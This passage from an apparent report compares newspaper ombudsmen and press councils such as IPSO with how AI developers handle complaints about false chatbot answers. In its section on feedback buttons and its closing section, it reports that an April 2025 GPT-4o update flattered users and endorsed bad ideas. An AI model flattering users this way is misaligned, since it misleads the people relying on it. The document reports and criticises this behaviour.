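The best contracts kept ombudsmen out of the newsroom's chain of command. Hoyt reported to nobody, and the Times could dismiss him only if he did no work or broke its written ethics guidelines. When Andrew Alexander joined the Post in 2009, he and his wife, a lawyer, couldn't work out from his one-page contract who could fire him. Under The Guardian's 2009 terms, only a vote of the Scott Trust, which owns the paper, could remove the readers' editor before the end of the term. Under its governance framework (The Scott Trust, 2025), however, the trust appoints the readers' editor on the editor-in-chief's advice, and the editor-in-chief sits on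 the trust's board.

Okrent insisted on a term that the Times couldn't renew. He announced the date of his last column in his first one, so that readers wouldn't suspect him of being nice to the paper in order to stay. The Guardian now appoints its readers' editor for three years. Its 2009 terms allowed reappointment, which left the motive Okrent wanted to remove. A fixed term protects the ombudsman, but the employer can still abolish the post. Liz Spayd, the last public editor of the Times, had expected to stay until the summer of 2018 but left a year early, within days of Sulzberger's memo.

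Guaranteed space matters because an ombudsman's only real power is to publish. At the Times, only a copy editor whom Okrent had approved saw his column before it was printed. The Guardian's editors can check the readers' editor's column for facts, style, spelling and grammar, but have no right to approve what it says. The Boston Globe's publisher could read the ombudsman's drafts and block them. Richard Chacón, ombudsman there in 2005 and 2006, nevertheless criticised the publisher for not disclosing that he was a part-owner of the Boston Red Sox baseball team, and the publisher let the column run. Under that rule, though, readers have to trust that the publisher hasn't blocked other columns.

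Without a separate budget, an ombudsman competes with reporters for money. Okrent recalled people at the Times asking whether they would rather have a public editor or a bureau chief in Albany, the state capital. Mark Prendergast, a former ombudsman at the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes, said publishers reasoned partly that the same salary would pay for one or two more reporters. A budget outside the newsroom would remove that comparison. The Guardian's 2009 terms don't mention one, and neither do the former public editors of the Times when they describe their contracts to Robinson.

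Since 2014, the Guardian has also let people appeal against the readers' editor's decisions to a review panel, whose members in 2023 included a media lawyer and a legal academic. The panel publishes all its decisions. But under the terms set by The Scott Trust (2023), it considers only whether the readers' editor's decision was reasonable on the correspondence it receives, and doesn't investigate the facts afresh. It can recommend a remedy but not order one. When the panel began, Ponsford (2014), in *Guardian's in-house alternative to IPSO is less independent and has less power*, objected that the paper was still handling its own complaints instead of joining an outside regulator.

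None of this protects an ombudsman from colleagues' disapproval. Barney Calame, the second public editor of the Times, had to judge a prominent 2005 investigation by Kurt Eichenwald into webcam pornography involving a teenager. Eichenwald had first approached the young man without revealing that he was a reporter. Calame worried that he might lose the paper a Pulitzer Prize. Nobody had threatened to dismiss him, but he told Robinson that pressure from Keller, the executive editor, had caused him to "pull back". He now thinks his first column was a little soft. When it emerged that Eichenwald had also paid the young man $2,000, Calame wrote a second, much more detailed column.

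Ombudsmen can also come to adopt the newsroom's views without being pressured. Hoyt told Poynter that he was working for the public but often found himself explaining the paper's values to them. Barry Mullin, ombudsman of the Winnipeg Free Press in Canada, told the Ryerson Review of Journalism that "you become an apologist for some of the failings of the newspaper."

### A finding against NPR

In 2013 Schumacher-Matos published an 80-page critique of an NPR series about Native American children in foster care in South Dakota. He concluded that NPR should not have aired the series, according to Poynter (2013). He thought it dismissed the question of child neglect, left out nearly all the social problems on the reservations, and failed to report that the tribes' own judges made many of the decisions to place children in foster care.

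NPR's managers conceded some mistakes but stood by the essentials of the series, according to Albert Lea Tribune's *Who holds the media accountable?*. Schumacher-Matos had no power to overrule them. Listeners got two opposing verdicts from the same organisation, which is more than most news organisations would give them, but they still had to decide which to believe.

The critique itself was part of the problem. Poynter's reviewer thought that Schumacher-Matos could have set out the errors and the missing context in one substantial column. Instead he spent much of his effort on how the reporters might have framed the story, which made a solid critique easier to dismiss. He also hadn't put his findings to the Native Americans the story was about. NPR could admit to a few factual errors and treat the rest as a difference of opinion.

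A similar dispute at the Times in 2011 ended no better. Arthur Brisbane, the public editor, criticised an article about the economics of shale gas. He thought the paper had relied on sources who were in active disputes with the people they criticised, and hadn't told readers. Brisbane published a reply from two editors, who said his column got many of the facts wrong. The reporter, Ian Urbina, told Robinson that Brisbane had made up his mind before they met.

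### The ombudsman at CBS News

In July 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, allowed Skydance to take over Paramount, which owns CBS. To win approval, Skydance had agreed to employ an ombudsman at CBS News for two years to evaluate complaints of bias. Paramount chose Kenneth Weinstein, who used to head the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He had little background in journalism and had donated to Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, according to Bauder (2025), in *CBS News' new ombudsman has background and duties that differ*.

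Viewers and employees can complain to Weinstein. If he thinks a complaint needs action, he takes it to two senior Paramount executives, who may then raise it with CBS News. The role is described in Straight Arrow News' *CBS hires conservative ombudsman as part of merger pledge to report bias* as a "transparency vehicle, not an oversight vehicle", which is odd because the job has no public duties.

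Weinstein published nothing about CBS's coverage or controversies in his first nine months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *CBS News hired an independent watchdog. What's he doing?* (2026). Two people told the reporters that he was scheduled to work one day a month, although one said he also answered queries on other days. In December 2025 the Democratic congressman Jamie Raskin sent him a formal complaint alleging that Trump had improperly influenced CBS's editorial decisions about his *60 Minutes* interview (Raskin 2025). Paramount's general counsel replied in Weinstein's place that CBS had edited the interview for length.

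Later that month CBS delayed a 60 Minutes report by Sharyn Alfonsi hours before it was due to air. She called the decision political, but CBS has denied editorial meddling. In *When the Watchdog Doesn't Bark*, Alfonsi says Weinstein never contacted her about it. In June 2026, after editor-in-chief Bari Weiss had fired three correspondents from the programme, a CNN presenter asked FCC chairman Brendan Carr whether Weinstein should investigate their complaints of interference. Carr said he didn't think so.

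In its defence, Paramount says Weinstein has independently assessed the issues brought to him and discussed them with its leaders when appropriate. NewscastStudio's *CBS News announces ombudsman, fulfilling pre-Skydance merger pledge* (2025) made the better argument that reporting to Paramount could separate the ombudsman from the news executives. At NPR, the ombudsman Elizabeth Jensen reported to the chief executive, who she said never interfered. Her successor, Kelly McBride, is also a senior vice president at the Poynter Institute, according to Michigan Public (2025), so she presumably doesn't depend on NPR alone for her career.

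The main difference is that NPR's ombudsmen publish their findings. A private adviser can still be useful. Louisville's first ombudsman had no column, but part of his job was to get corrections into the paper. Nobody outside Paramount can tell whether Weinstein has found any errors. If he has found that the complaints were baseless, CBS's journalists can't cite him in their defence. The separation from news executives is little help to Alfonsi or Raskin, who complained of political pressure from above the newsroom, because Paramount's executives would receive any finding that they or their colleagues had applied that pressure.

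In September 2026 Paramount agreed to set up another body, a five-person board to protect CNN and CBS News from the influence of owners and shareholders. It did so to settle a lawsuit by 12 state attorneys general over its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns CNN. Paramount's directors will choose all five members, according to *Can Paramount's CNN and CBS News Oversight Board Actually Work?* (Katz, 2026). Alfonsi objected that the board would report to the company's chief compliance officer, not to the public.

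Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The CNN "independence board" is a worthless, First Amendment nightmare* makes the same objection about who appoints the board, and adds that if state officials can punish Paramount for what the board does or fails to do, they gain some influence over the news. The FCC's condition raises the same problem. An ombudsman whose post exists because a regulator required it needs protection from the regulator as well as from the employer.

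### Do ombudsmen make the news more accurate?

Nobody knows whether an ombudsman paid by a news organisation can judge it independently, because most of the research measures opinions. According to Poynter, editors and ombudsmen surveyed by Kenneth Starck and Julie Eisele around 2000 agreed that the ombudsman process increases fairness and accuracy, as they would be expected to. But Starck, who had been an ombudsman, told The Christian Science Monitor that some ombudsmen did more public relations than representing the public. In Portugal, Fidalgo surveyed journalists about the ombudsman's role. A survey like this can show how a newsroom regards the job, but not whether the newsroom makes fewer mistakes.

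Readers seem to trust newspapers with ombudsmen more, but the ombudsmen may not be the reason. In a survey by the American Society of Newspaper Editors, readers gave more credence to papers that had one, according to Zagoria (1986). European Journalism Observatory's *The Mediators* reports that several American studies found a positive effect on both credibility and quality. But it also notes that the 35 American ombudsmen at the time worked at the papers with the largest circulations, which readers may have trusted more for other reasons, such as having more reporters. Jamie Gold, who spent ten years in the role at the Los Angeles Times, told Poynter she didn't know whether an ombudsman adds to credibility.

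Analysing ombudsmen's columns could show how often they side with complainants, but not whether anything changed afterwards. A better test would repeat Scott Maier's survey of sources at the same papers before and after they appointed an ombudsman, and compare how many errors the papers made and corrected. Without such a study, the best evidence is ombudsmen's recollections, and Spayd's is discouraging. She told Robinson she wasn't sure she could point to any really big change at the Times that came from its public editors, although she thought they had told readers things about the paper that they wouldn't otherwise have known.

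At least one case on a smaller scale was a clear success. The Post began to clear its backlog of correction requests after Alexander exposed it. Anyone could count the requests, so his editors had much less to argue about than NPR's managers did.

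## How well do press councils handle complaints about accuracy?

In many countries, readers who are not satisfied with the response from a newspaper or its ombudsman can go to a press council, which rules on complaints under a written code. At their best, press councils rule carefully and make newspapers publish the rulings. But they can take months, and the British council investigates only a small share of the complaints it receives. Many councils also have authority only over publishers that chose to join.

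Complaints about accuracy are a large part of press councils' work. Researchers at Ghent University analysed 333 decisions by nine European councils and found that accuracy caused more trouble than any other principle, according to AIPCE's *Complaints to European media councils are mostly about lack of truth*. In Britain, 78% of complaints in 2025 alleged inaccuracy, according to Journalism.co.uk's *IPSO Annual Report*.

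### The family with five holidays

On 25 May 2025 the Telegraph's website published an article about a couple who earned £345,000 a year and could no longer afford five holidays because of rising private school fees. The next day Ian Fraser, a freelance journalist, complained to the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), the press council for most of Britain's large newspapers. He didn't believe the family existed, because the photographs were stock images from 2012 and 2014 and the article said the couple had baulked at paying their gardener another £15 a year despite their income. IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026) describes how the complaint was handled.

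IPSO's staff first assess whether an article might have breached the Editors' Code, the rulebook for its members. According to IPSO's *Our complaints process*, complainants who hear nothing within 21 days should assume that IPSO has closed the case, though it always replies to people complaining about coverage of themselves. Anyone can complain about a significant inaccuracy on a general point of fact, whereas normally only those directly affected can complain about harassment or intrusion. Fraser could therefore complain about the article's accuracy despite having no connection with the family. Several people had complained about the article, and IPSO chose him as the "lead" complainant, investigating his case on behalf of them all.

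IPSO then normally refers the complaint to the newspaper and gives the two sides up to 28 days to settle it. It does this because an editor can offer things IPSO can't order, such as a new article or a change to the paper's internal records. The Telegraph had removed the article seven hours after publishing it. On 18 June it published an apology, which it linked from its homepage for a day. In the apology, the paper admitted that the photographs showed other people and that it hadn't been able to verify the details. Fraser replied that 24 days was too long and that the apology didn't explain how an apparently fabricated article had got into the paper.

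If the two sides can't agree, a complaints officer questions them both and keeps trying to mediate. In one case, IPSO asked the Telegraph how it had come to publish an article. The paper refused to explain, saying its internal investigation was confidential.

The case then went to IPSO's Complaints Committee, which can use only material that both sides have seen. The committee never learned how the story came about, but it could still decide the complaint because it expects newspapers to show what care they took. The Telegraph had given no evidence of adequate checks, so the committee found a breach. It also rejected the apology as a remedy, because the paper couldn't say which of the remaining details were false. The committee ordered the Telegraph to publish the adjudication, a ruling against the paper which the committee had written, because there was no true version to put in a correction.

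This approach to evidence would suit complaints about AI systems. A complainant can rarely prove why a chatbot gave a false answer, and the developer may prefer not to say. Under the committee's reasoning, a refusal to explain would count against the developer.

IPSO concluded the case on 12 February 2026, eight and a half months after Fraser complained, but its ruling doesn't explain where the family came from. A trade publication with no formal powers found out more than the regulator. Tobitt reported in *Telegraph declines to tell regulator how fake banker story got published* that a real journalist had written the article after a phone interview that a PR working for a financial planning firm had set up, and that the man on the phone had given a false name.

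### Where the correction goes

The code requires newspapers to correct significant inaccuracies "promptly and with due prominence". According to IPSO's *Complaints FAQs*, due prominence means a position proportionate to the original article and the breach, which the committee chooses. The Telegraph had to link to the adjudication from the top half of its homepage for 24 hours and add another link to its earlier apology.

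Press Gazette lost a case of its own in 2026. It had reported in a sub-headline that a man made a damaging admission at a council meeting, without making clear that he denies saying it. IPSO ordered the correction to go directly under the headline because the claim was so prominent. This placement is better than the usual note at the foot of the article, but readers who never return to the page still won't see it, and IPSO's remedies in these two cases didn't include notifying them.

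Complainants settle with the newspaper far more often than they win a ruling. In August 2024 the Hull Daily Mail told homeowners that they could be fined up to £500 for failing to display a house number, citing a Street Naming and Numbering Regulation 1999 that does not exist. Ben Munro, a reader, complained to IPSO and said he believed AI had generated the article, according to HoldtheFrontPage's *Regional daily website posted guide to non-existent property law*. The paper said it had found the information online. It amended the article and added a footnote, and once IPSO began investigating, it offered to remove the article and publish a separate correction. Munro also asked for the copies on its sister papers' websites to be removed, and they were removed that December.

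This was a better result for readers than Fraser's, because it took about four months from publication and dealt with every copy in the group. But the committee makes no finding when a complaint is settled, so nobody ruled on whether the paper had breached the code or established whether a chatbot had invented the regulation. Other newspapers therefore had less to learn from the case.

### IPSO's figures for 2025

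Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025* gives the outcomes of complaints IPSO investigated, and Journalism.co.uk gives the number of complaints IPSO didn't investigate.

| Complaints to IPSO in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Received | 6,534 |
| Closed without investigation | 5,729 |
| Investigated | 555 |
| Investigated: resolved with the complainant | 193 |
| Investigated: set aside because another complaint took the lead | 191 |
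| Investigated: not upheld | 62 |
| Investigated: not pursued by the complainant | 56 |
| Investigated: upheld | 53 |

The remaining 250 complaints were still open or had led to advice or other help. The 5,729 uninvestigated complaints include some that IPSO could consider but judged to show no possible breach, so Journalism.co.uk can't be right to describe them all as outside IPSO's remit. The published totals therefore don't clearly show how many complaints were within its remit.

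IPSO and its critics draw opposite conclusions from these numbers. Nathan Sparkes and Tom Chivers, who write for Hacked Off, which campaigns for tougher press regulation, stress in *Untrusted and unaccountable* (2026) that IPSO upheld just 1% of complaints. IPSO stresses that 68% of its investigations had a favourable outcome for the complainant. Getting 68% requires adding the upheld and resolved complaints and leaving the 191 duplicates out of the total. Press Gazette reported the figure as the share of complainants who were satisfied, but the figure counts every settlement as favourable, however the complainant felt. Sparkes and Chivers say that many complainants accept a token remedy because the process has exhausted them.

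The 1% figure is a poor measure of whether IPSO decides cases fairly, because anyone with an email address can complain and many complaints will be about opinions the reader dislikes. A better measure is the share upheld among complaints decided on their merits. IPSO upheld 53 of 115, or 46%. The Swiss Press Council upheld 20 wholly or partly and rejected 25, a rate of 44%, according to Schweizer Presserat's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). On this comparison, IPSO's committee doesn't look unusually lenient towards newspapers.

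IPSO's staff might still be rejecting good complaints before the committee sees them. Sparkes and Chivers say that they have seen this happen and that IPSO doesn't publish its reasons for most rejections. An outsider could check by rereading a random sample of the rejected complaints, which would be more informative than further argument about percentages.

IPSO took an average of 81 days to deal with a complaint about a possible breach and 12 days to dismiss one that showed none. Sparkes and Chivers report that complaints taken to a ruling last five to six months. They also count almost a thousand complaints that IPSO recorded as "not pursued", only 56 of which had reached an investigation. Some complainants may have lost interest, but when unpaid readers have to answer letters from a newspaper's lawyers, some with good cases will give up.

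### The fine that IPSO has never imposed

IPSO can fine a publisher up to £1 million after a standards investigation. It has never opened one, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026). The panel, an official body that certifies press regulators, also points out that IPSO can't require a newspaper to apologise.

Sparkes and Chivers say breaches must be both serious and systemic to meet IPSO's high threshold for a formal investigation, and that some publishers have met it. In 2024 the Jewish Chronicle removed a freelance journalist's series of articles about the war in Gaza. IPSO looked into the matter, decided the paper had acted swiftly, and worked with it on its standards without a formal investigation. The Telegraph had 12 breaches in 2025, more than any other British news brand, and refused to answer IPSO's main question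 in the Fraser case.

IPSO argues that an adjudication is itself a strong deterrent because editors hate publicising their mistakes to readers and competitors. This is plausible, since the Telegraph is unlikely to have put the ruling on its homepage voluntarily. But twelve breaches in a year suggest that the embarrassment wears off, although the number is hard to interpret because a large newspaper publishes so many articles.

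A bigger weakness is that IPSO mostly waits for complaints. In *Express had most IPSO breaches in 2024*, Press Gazette says it found around 100 articles from IPSO members that contained entirely fictitious information. Scott Maier's surveys showed that few people who spot an error report it. Readers who believe an invented story have no reason to complain.

### Who pays, who appoints and who writes the code

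Britain has argued about the independence of its press councils for decades. The fiercest dispute began in 2011, when it emerged that the News of the World, a Sunday tabloid, had hacked a murdered schoolgirl's voicemail. The government appointed a judge, Lord Justice Leveson, to examine the conduct of the press. In 2012 he found that the Press Complaints Commission (PCC), IPSO's predecessor, had never really been a regulator. It dealt with complaints but lacked the powers and independence to investigate the newspapers that funded it.

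Serving editors sat on the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) and wrote its code. The PCC's 2006 report lists the editors of the Daily Mail and the Daily Express as members, alongside an accountant, a solicitor and a retired rear admiral. In 2009 the PCC looked into phone hacking and accepted the News of the World's assurances, a conclusion it later had to withdraw. Publishers could also leave the PCC, as the owner of the Express did in 2011.

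IPSO replaced the PCC in 2014. It binds its members by contract, and no serving editor sits on its Complaints Committee, which is a real improvement. Publishers still fund it, and they agreed a new funding settlement in 2024, according to IPSO's *10 years of regulated journalism*. Editors still hold most of the seats on the committee that writes the code. A separate panel appoints IPSO's board and Complaints Committee. IPSO helps to fill that panel, which is circular but keeps the choice out of the publishers' hands. When Lord Triesman resigned from the panel in 2025, IPSO planned to find his replacement, according to its *Committee May Minutes 2025* (2025).

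IPSO commissioned reviews of itself from two former senior civil servants, Sir Joseph Pilling in 2016 and Sir Bill Jeffrey in 2023, and both broadly concluded that it acted independently. The Press Recognition Panel disagrees and calls IPSO a "de facto trade body". A Royal Charter established the panel after the Leveson Inquiry to work independently of politicians and the press. IPSO has never applied for the panel's approval. The panel also has an interest in the dispute, since it has little to do while most large publishers stay outside its system.

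Only one regulator, Impress, has obtained recognition from the Press Recognition Panel, and most of its members are small publishers. Impress cites this recognition as outside proof of independence that IPSO lacks. Its opponents reply that its early funding came from a family trust of Max Mosley, the former motor racing chief, who had won a privacy case against the News of the World. Publishers suspect a regulator of seeking revenge if a wealthy critic of the press funds it. Having publishers pay instead raises a different doubt, because the public then suspects the regulator of leniency.

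On accuracy, the code matters less than funding, because a rule against publishing inaccurate information would read much the same whoever wrote it. Editors have more influence through the procedural rules, such as the threshold for a standards investigation, which determine how often the council applies the code to them.

### Three ways to make publishers obey

Sweden has the oldest press council, which journalists' and publishers' organisations founded in 1916. Since 1969 a press ombudsman has examined complaints first and passed the serious ones to the council. Newspapers that lose must publish the ruling and pay a fee. No law forces newspapers to take part, but nearly all the significant ones do, so a paper that left would stand out. The ombudsman accepts complaints only from people whom the coverage affects personally, so Fraser couldn't have brought his complaint there.

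The United States tried a voluntary system without this support. The National News Council opened in 1973 with money from foundations. It could only publish its findings, so it depended on news organisations to report them, and few did. The New York Times refused to cooperate from the start. The council closed in 1984.

Some big publishers ignore their press council even when they belong to it. The German Press Council, which is also voluntary, reprimanded the Berliner Zeitung's website for falsely reporting that a group of Afghans had missed a flight to Germany because they were shopping. They had missed it because a wheelchair wasn't available. The site didn't correct the article, even after it received a complaint forwarded by the council and the outlet it had used as its source reported that the claim was false. Stern's website said it had corrected or withdrawn another false story, but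 it had only changed the publication date, according to Deutscher Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026).

In Britain, The Guardian, the Financial Times, The Independent and the Evening Standard don't belong to a press council and handle complaints themselves. Members of the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) have also negotiated limits on what it can consider. It can't consider some online-only articles by three of its largest publishers about events and people outside the UK.

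A government can reward newspapers for joining a press council. In Ireland, an ombudsman decides complaints and the Press Council of Ireland hears appeals. Under the Defamation Act 2009, a newspaper that was sued could argue that it had published fairly and reasonably on a matter of public interest, and the court could consider whether it belonged to the council and followed its code. Ireland's national newspapers joined, but the reward may not be the only reason. When publishers set up the council in 2007, the government was also threatening them with a privacy law.

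Britain legislated for a harsher incentive in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. Under it, a newspaper outside a recognised regulator could have had to pay both sides' legal costs in a libel or privacy case, even if it won. Newspapers called this blackmail, and no government brought the section into force before Parliament repealed it in 2024. Publishers therefore gave up little by staying outside the recognition system. In *PRP launches Call for Information* (2026), the Press Recognition Panel is still asking what might persuade them to join.

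A 1991 law gives Denmark's Press Council authority over all newspapers and broadcasters, and over online media that register. The council can order an outlet to publish its ruling, and an editor who refuses can face a fine or a short prison sentence. The justice minister appoints the members, but the journalists' union, the media and public bodies nominate most of them, and the Supreme Court's president nominates the lawyer who chairs it. Denmark regularly ranks among the freest countries in the world for journalists, so its experience doesn't support British editors' long-standing warning that any such law would let politicians control the press.

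The Danish council can't fine an outlet for an error, only for refusing to publish a ruling. The law therefore secures publicity for rulings, which the American council never managed to get. Of the three arrangements, this seems the best for corrections, because the rulings reach readers without depending on the publisher's goodwill. It does require the public to trust the government with such a law.

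### What the councils have decided about AI

In March 2026 the German Press Council reprimanded Business Insider's German site for a first-person article about the loneliness of working from home with a small child. The named author was an AI. The site had deleted the article, but the council still found that it had breached its duties to be truthful, take care and correct errors.

The German council, Deutscher Presserat, announced an addition to the preamble of its code in *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024). It makes anyone who commits to the code responsible for all their editorial content, including artificially generated content. IPSO takes the same view without changing its code. Steigenberger writes in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that responsibility "always rests with the publisher", whatever tools the newsroom used.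 Impress published its own guidance for newsrooms, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Kosovo's council added rules on AI to its code, according to Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Press Council Updates Code of Ethics to Combat AI Risks*.

The Swiss and German press councils disagree about whether newsrooms should have to label AI content. The Swiss Press Council's guidelines, *AI in Journalism* (2026), say newsrooms should mark content they produced with an AI program and name its sources as they would for any other article. The German council saw no need for compulsory labels. For factual errors, labels matter less than sources. Even if AI did write the Hull article, a label wouldn't have told readers which of the laws it mentioned were real, but a link to each law would have exposed the one that didn't exist at once.

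AI has also made it easier to complain. In May 2026 IPSO received nearly 25,000 complaints about newspaper coverage of Misan Harriman, chair of the Southbank Centre, a London arts venue. They came through NewsCord, a platform that writes detailed complaint letters in one click. According to *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints* (Ponsford, 2026), IPSO often received several differently worded complaints about the same article, apparently from the same person. Some people objected that they hadn't realised the platform would pass their details to IPSO. IPSO asked the data protection regulator for guidance and wrote to everyone who had complained through NewsCord.

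The number of complaints is irrelevant to whether an article is accurate, and 25,000 letters may contain no more evidence than one. NewsCord's founder, however, told The New Arab that the volume was too large to ignore. IPSO was already processing Harriman's own complaints in the usual way. When it receives many complaints about the same error, IPSO chooses a lead complaint and treats them as one case. An AI developer could treat a class of errors in much the same way. Sparkes and Chivers object that the lead complaint may not be the strongest and that others may identify further breaches. IPSO could meet that objection by checking the whole group for separate allegations before choosing a lead complaint.

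None of these councils offers a way to complain about an AI company's own answers. IPSO considers complaints only about its member newspapers and magazines, according to its *What we handle complaints about*, and neither Google nor OpenAI is a member. The German rule covers anyone who commits to the code, so a developer could conceivably volunteer, but the code is about editorial content, and a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers aren't editorial. Google showed the false summary about Ashley MacIsaac directly to readers, so he had no newspaper to complain about. If an IPSO newspaper had printed the summary, he could have complained about the newspaper, and it couldn't have excused itself by blaming Google.

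## What do AI developers do now when someone reports a false answer?

Someone in Ashley MacIsaac's position has to complain to the AI company itself. The large developers all let people report a bad answer, but they rarely promise a reply, and when they do act, they usually don't tell anyone else what was wrong. Privacy law gives somewhat stronger rights to people whom an answer describes falsely. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tried a more open approach with its AI-written encyclopedia, Grokipedia, but the public record of corrections there broke down within six months.

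### Buttons and forms

The table compares four ways to report a false answer. The details for OpenAI and Google come from OpenAI's help page on reporting content, OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, and Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Those for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, come from its privacy policy as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies.

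| Route | What the company does with the report | What the complainant can expect |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: thumbs-down or report form | Staff may review it and filter out unreliable sources | No reply promised |
| ChatGPT: request to remove personal data | Staff weigh privacy against other interests | A decision, then a complaint to a privacy regulator |
| AI Overviews: "Report a problem" | Google uses it to improve the feature | No reply promised |
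| Claude: request to correct personal data | Anthropic makes a "reasonable effort" to correct it | No guarantee of a correction |

On these pages, OpenAI and Google don't promise to give reasons or publish the outcome. The pages also offer no separate route for a publisher whose article an answer has misreported, so a newspaper uses the same button as its readers. Large publishers can presumably contact someone at the company directly.

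OpenAI's report form is for content that may break its terms of use or the law, so it doesn't cover a simple factual error such as a wrong date for a battle. Google's button suits factual errors better, because users can mark a summary as inaccurate and explain why. Google also attaches the user's latest search and its results to the report, so staff can see what the search returned when the user complained, even if the answer has since changed. Anthropic accepts reports of inaccurate answers through a thumbs-down button or by email, according to ConductAtlas. Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and xAI's chatbot Grok have feedback buttons too.

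Pressing a button takes a second, which is an advantage given how few of the sources in Scott Maier's surveys bothered to report an error. But a developer can't tell from a thumbs-down alone whether the answer was false, rude or just too long. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later said that it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and that this had probably helped make the model too agreeable. People like some false answers, so a developer that trains on these ratings can make its model less accurate.

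It is also hard to find out who is responsible. Readers of The New York Times could write to Greg Brock about an error, but when Aaronson and Moreno (2026) searched the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek for the person accountable for responsible AI, they found that none of the four named one. Their paper, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, is about users' rights and welfare more than accuracy, but someone complaining about a false answer has the same difficulty.

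### Complaints from people described falsely

OpenAI lets anyone, with or without an account, ask it to keep inaccurate information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. The person must send proof of identity, links to the relevant chats, and detailed reasons. OpenAI then considers, among other things, whether the person has a public role, how sensitive the information is, and whether the public has an interest in it.

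Providing the links would be hard for someone like MacIsaac, who learned of the false summary from people who had read it. If ChatGPT had made the claim in a private chat, he would have needed that user's link or had to get ChatGPT to repeat it. He would also have had trouble providing evidence. OpenAI says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts" and relies on what the complainant sends. It gives weight to authoritative sources such as court decisions, but courts don't issue decisions stating that a man was never charged.

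In the Telegraph case, IPSO put the burden on the publisher. OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for not accepting that burden, since it has no reporter to question and no interview to replay. But it is much better placed than the complainant to find out whether a false claim came from a web page or from the model's weights, and it could at least tell the complainant which.

People can use the form to have information removed, but not to have it corrected. OpenAI's privacy policy is broader and lets people request "a correction or removal", according to ConductAtlas. In 2024 the privacy campaign group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a public figure who had made such a request. OpenAI had refused, claiming it couldn't correct the data without affecting how ChatGPT filtered everything else about the person, according to The Decoder. Anthropic warns that the complexity of its models may make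 a correction impossible. It also says that it doesn't link personal data in its training text to specific individuals, which limits its ability to find the data a complaint is about. Google's privacy information for Gemini, updated in August 2026, has a section on getting inaccurate personal data in the chatbot's answers corrected.

In 2024, OpenAI received 76,626 requests worldwide to correct personal data, denied 1,066 of them, and responded in less than 72 hours on average, according to its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026). Most of the requests were probably about users' own account details, since the totals cover all personal data and the example OpenAI gives of a reason for denial is that it couldn't verify the account. OpenAI doesn't say how many requests concerned false answers, so we can't tell how often it corrects them.

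Privacy law also helps only if the false answer is about an identifiable person. Nobody has a personal right to correct an invented regulation or a false statement about a medical test, although such errors can do more harm than a wrong date of birth. Even people with strong personal claims have sometimes had to go to court, as in Munich, after notices to Google failed.

### Two fixes that followed press coverage

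Publicising an error can work better than reporting it through a form. In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple about an iPhone feature that used AI to summarise notifications. The feature had turned a group of BBC alerts into the false claim that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name. Another summary described Luke Littler as the world darts champion before he had played the final.

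Apple first promised to make it clearer when a notification was an AI summary. Then, in January 2025, it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. It brought them back later that year as an option, with a warning that they might change the meaning of a headline.

The public learned from the BBC what had been wrong. Apple doesn't appear to have published a list of the false headlines or sent a correction to anyone who had seen them. The phones themselves generated the summaries, so Apple may not have known which phones had displayed the Mangione claim. It could still have sent a notice to every phone with the feature switched on. The Guardian has sent its readers a correction to a phone alert, so the idea is plausible.

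Google said even less about its health summaries. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading medical information, including "normal" ranges for liver blood tests that did not account for age or sex. Doctors and charities feared that seriously ill people would think their results were fine and skip an appointment. Google then stopped showing summaries for some of these searches, but The Guardian found that slightly rewording a search could still produce a summary. Google told the paper that it doesn't comment on individual removals, and that it makes broad improvements when summaries miss some context.

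Readers of The Guardian knew what had been wrong with the liver summaries, but someone who had relied on one and searched again would have found only that it was gone. Google published neither a correction nor a clarification. It could argue that the ranges were incomplete rather than false, in which case a newspaper might have called its notice a clarification.

Google had been more open two years earlier. Soon after it launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, people shared screenshots of absurd overviews, including one that advised eating rocks. Google (2024) acknowledged "odd and erroneous overviews" in a public post. It traced the rock advice to a satirical article that another website had republished, and described changes meant to prevent similar mistakes. This came close to a public correction, because Google identified a particular answer, admitted it was wrong and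 explained its source.

Google also used the post to defend itself, saying that a very large number of the screenshots were fake. A corrections log could therefore help developers as well as embarrass them, because a company with a reliable public record of its real errors would find it easier to disown invented ones.

### Explaining a fault without correcting a claim

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with the flattering version of GPT-4o. In the second, it said the update had passed its tests even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Anthropic published a similar account in September 2025, after weeks of complaints that Claude's answers had got worse. It had found three bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to one model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese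 characters into English answers.

These accounts explain causes better than most newspaper corrections do. Bugeja and Peterson found virtually no newspaper corrections that included a step to prevent another error, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both described several. Software companies have long published such reports after their services fail, so the AI developers' engineers already knew the practice.

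But the accounts describe how a model behaved over days or weeks, and they don't identify the false statements it made. Someone who asked Claude about a drug dose in August 2025 could learn from Anthropic that the answer might have been worse than usual, but not whether it was wrong. Anthropic couldn't easily have told them, because it would have had to check an enormous number of private answers one by one.

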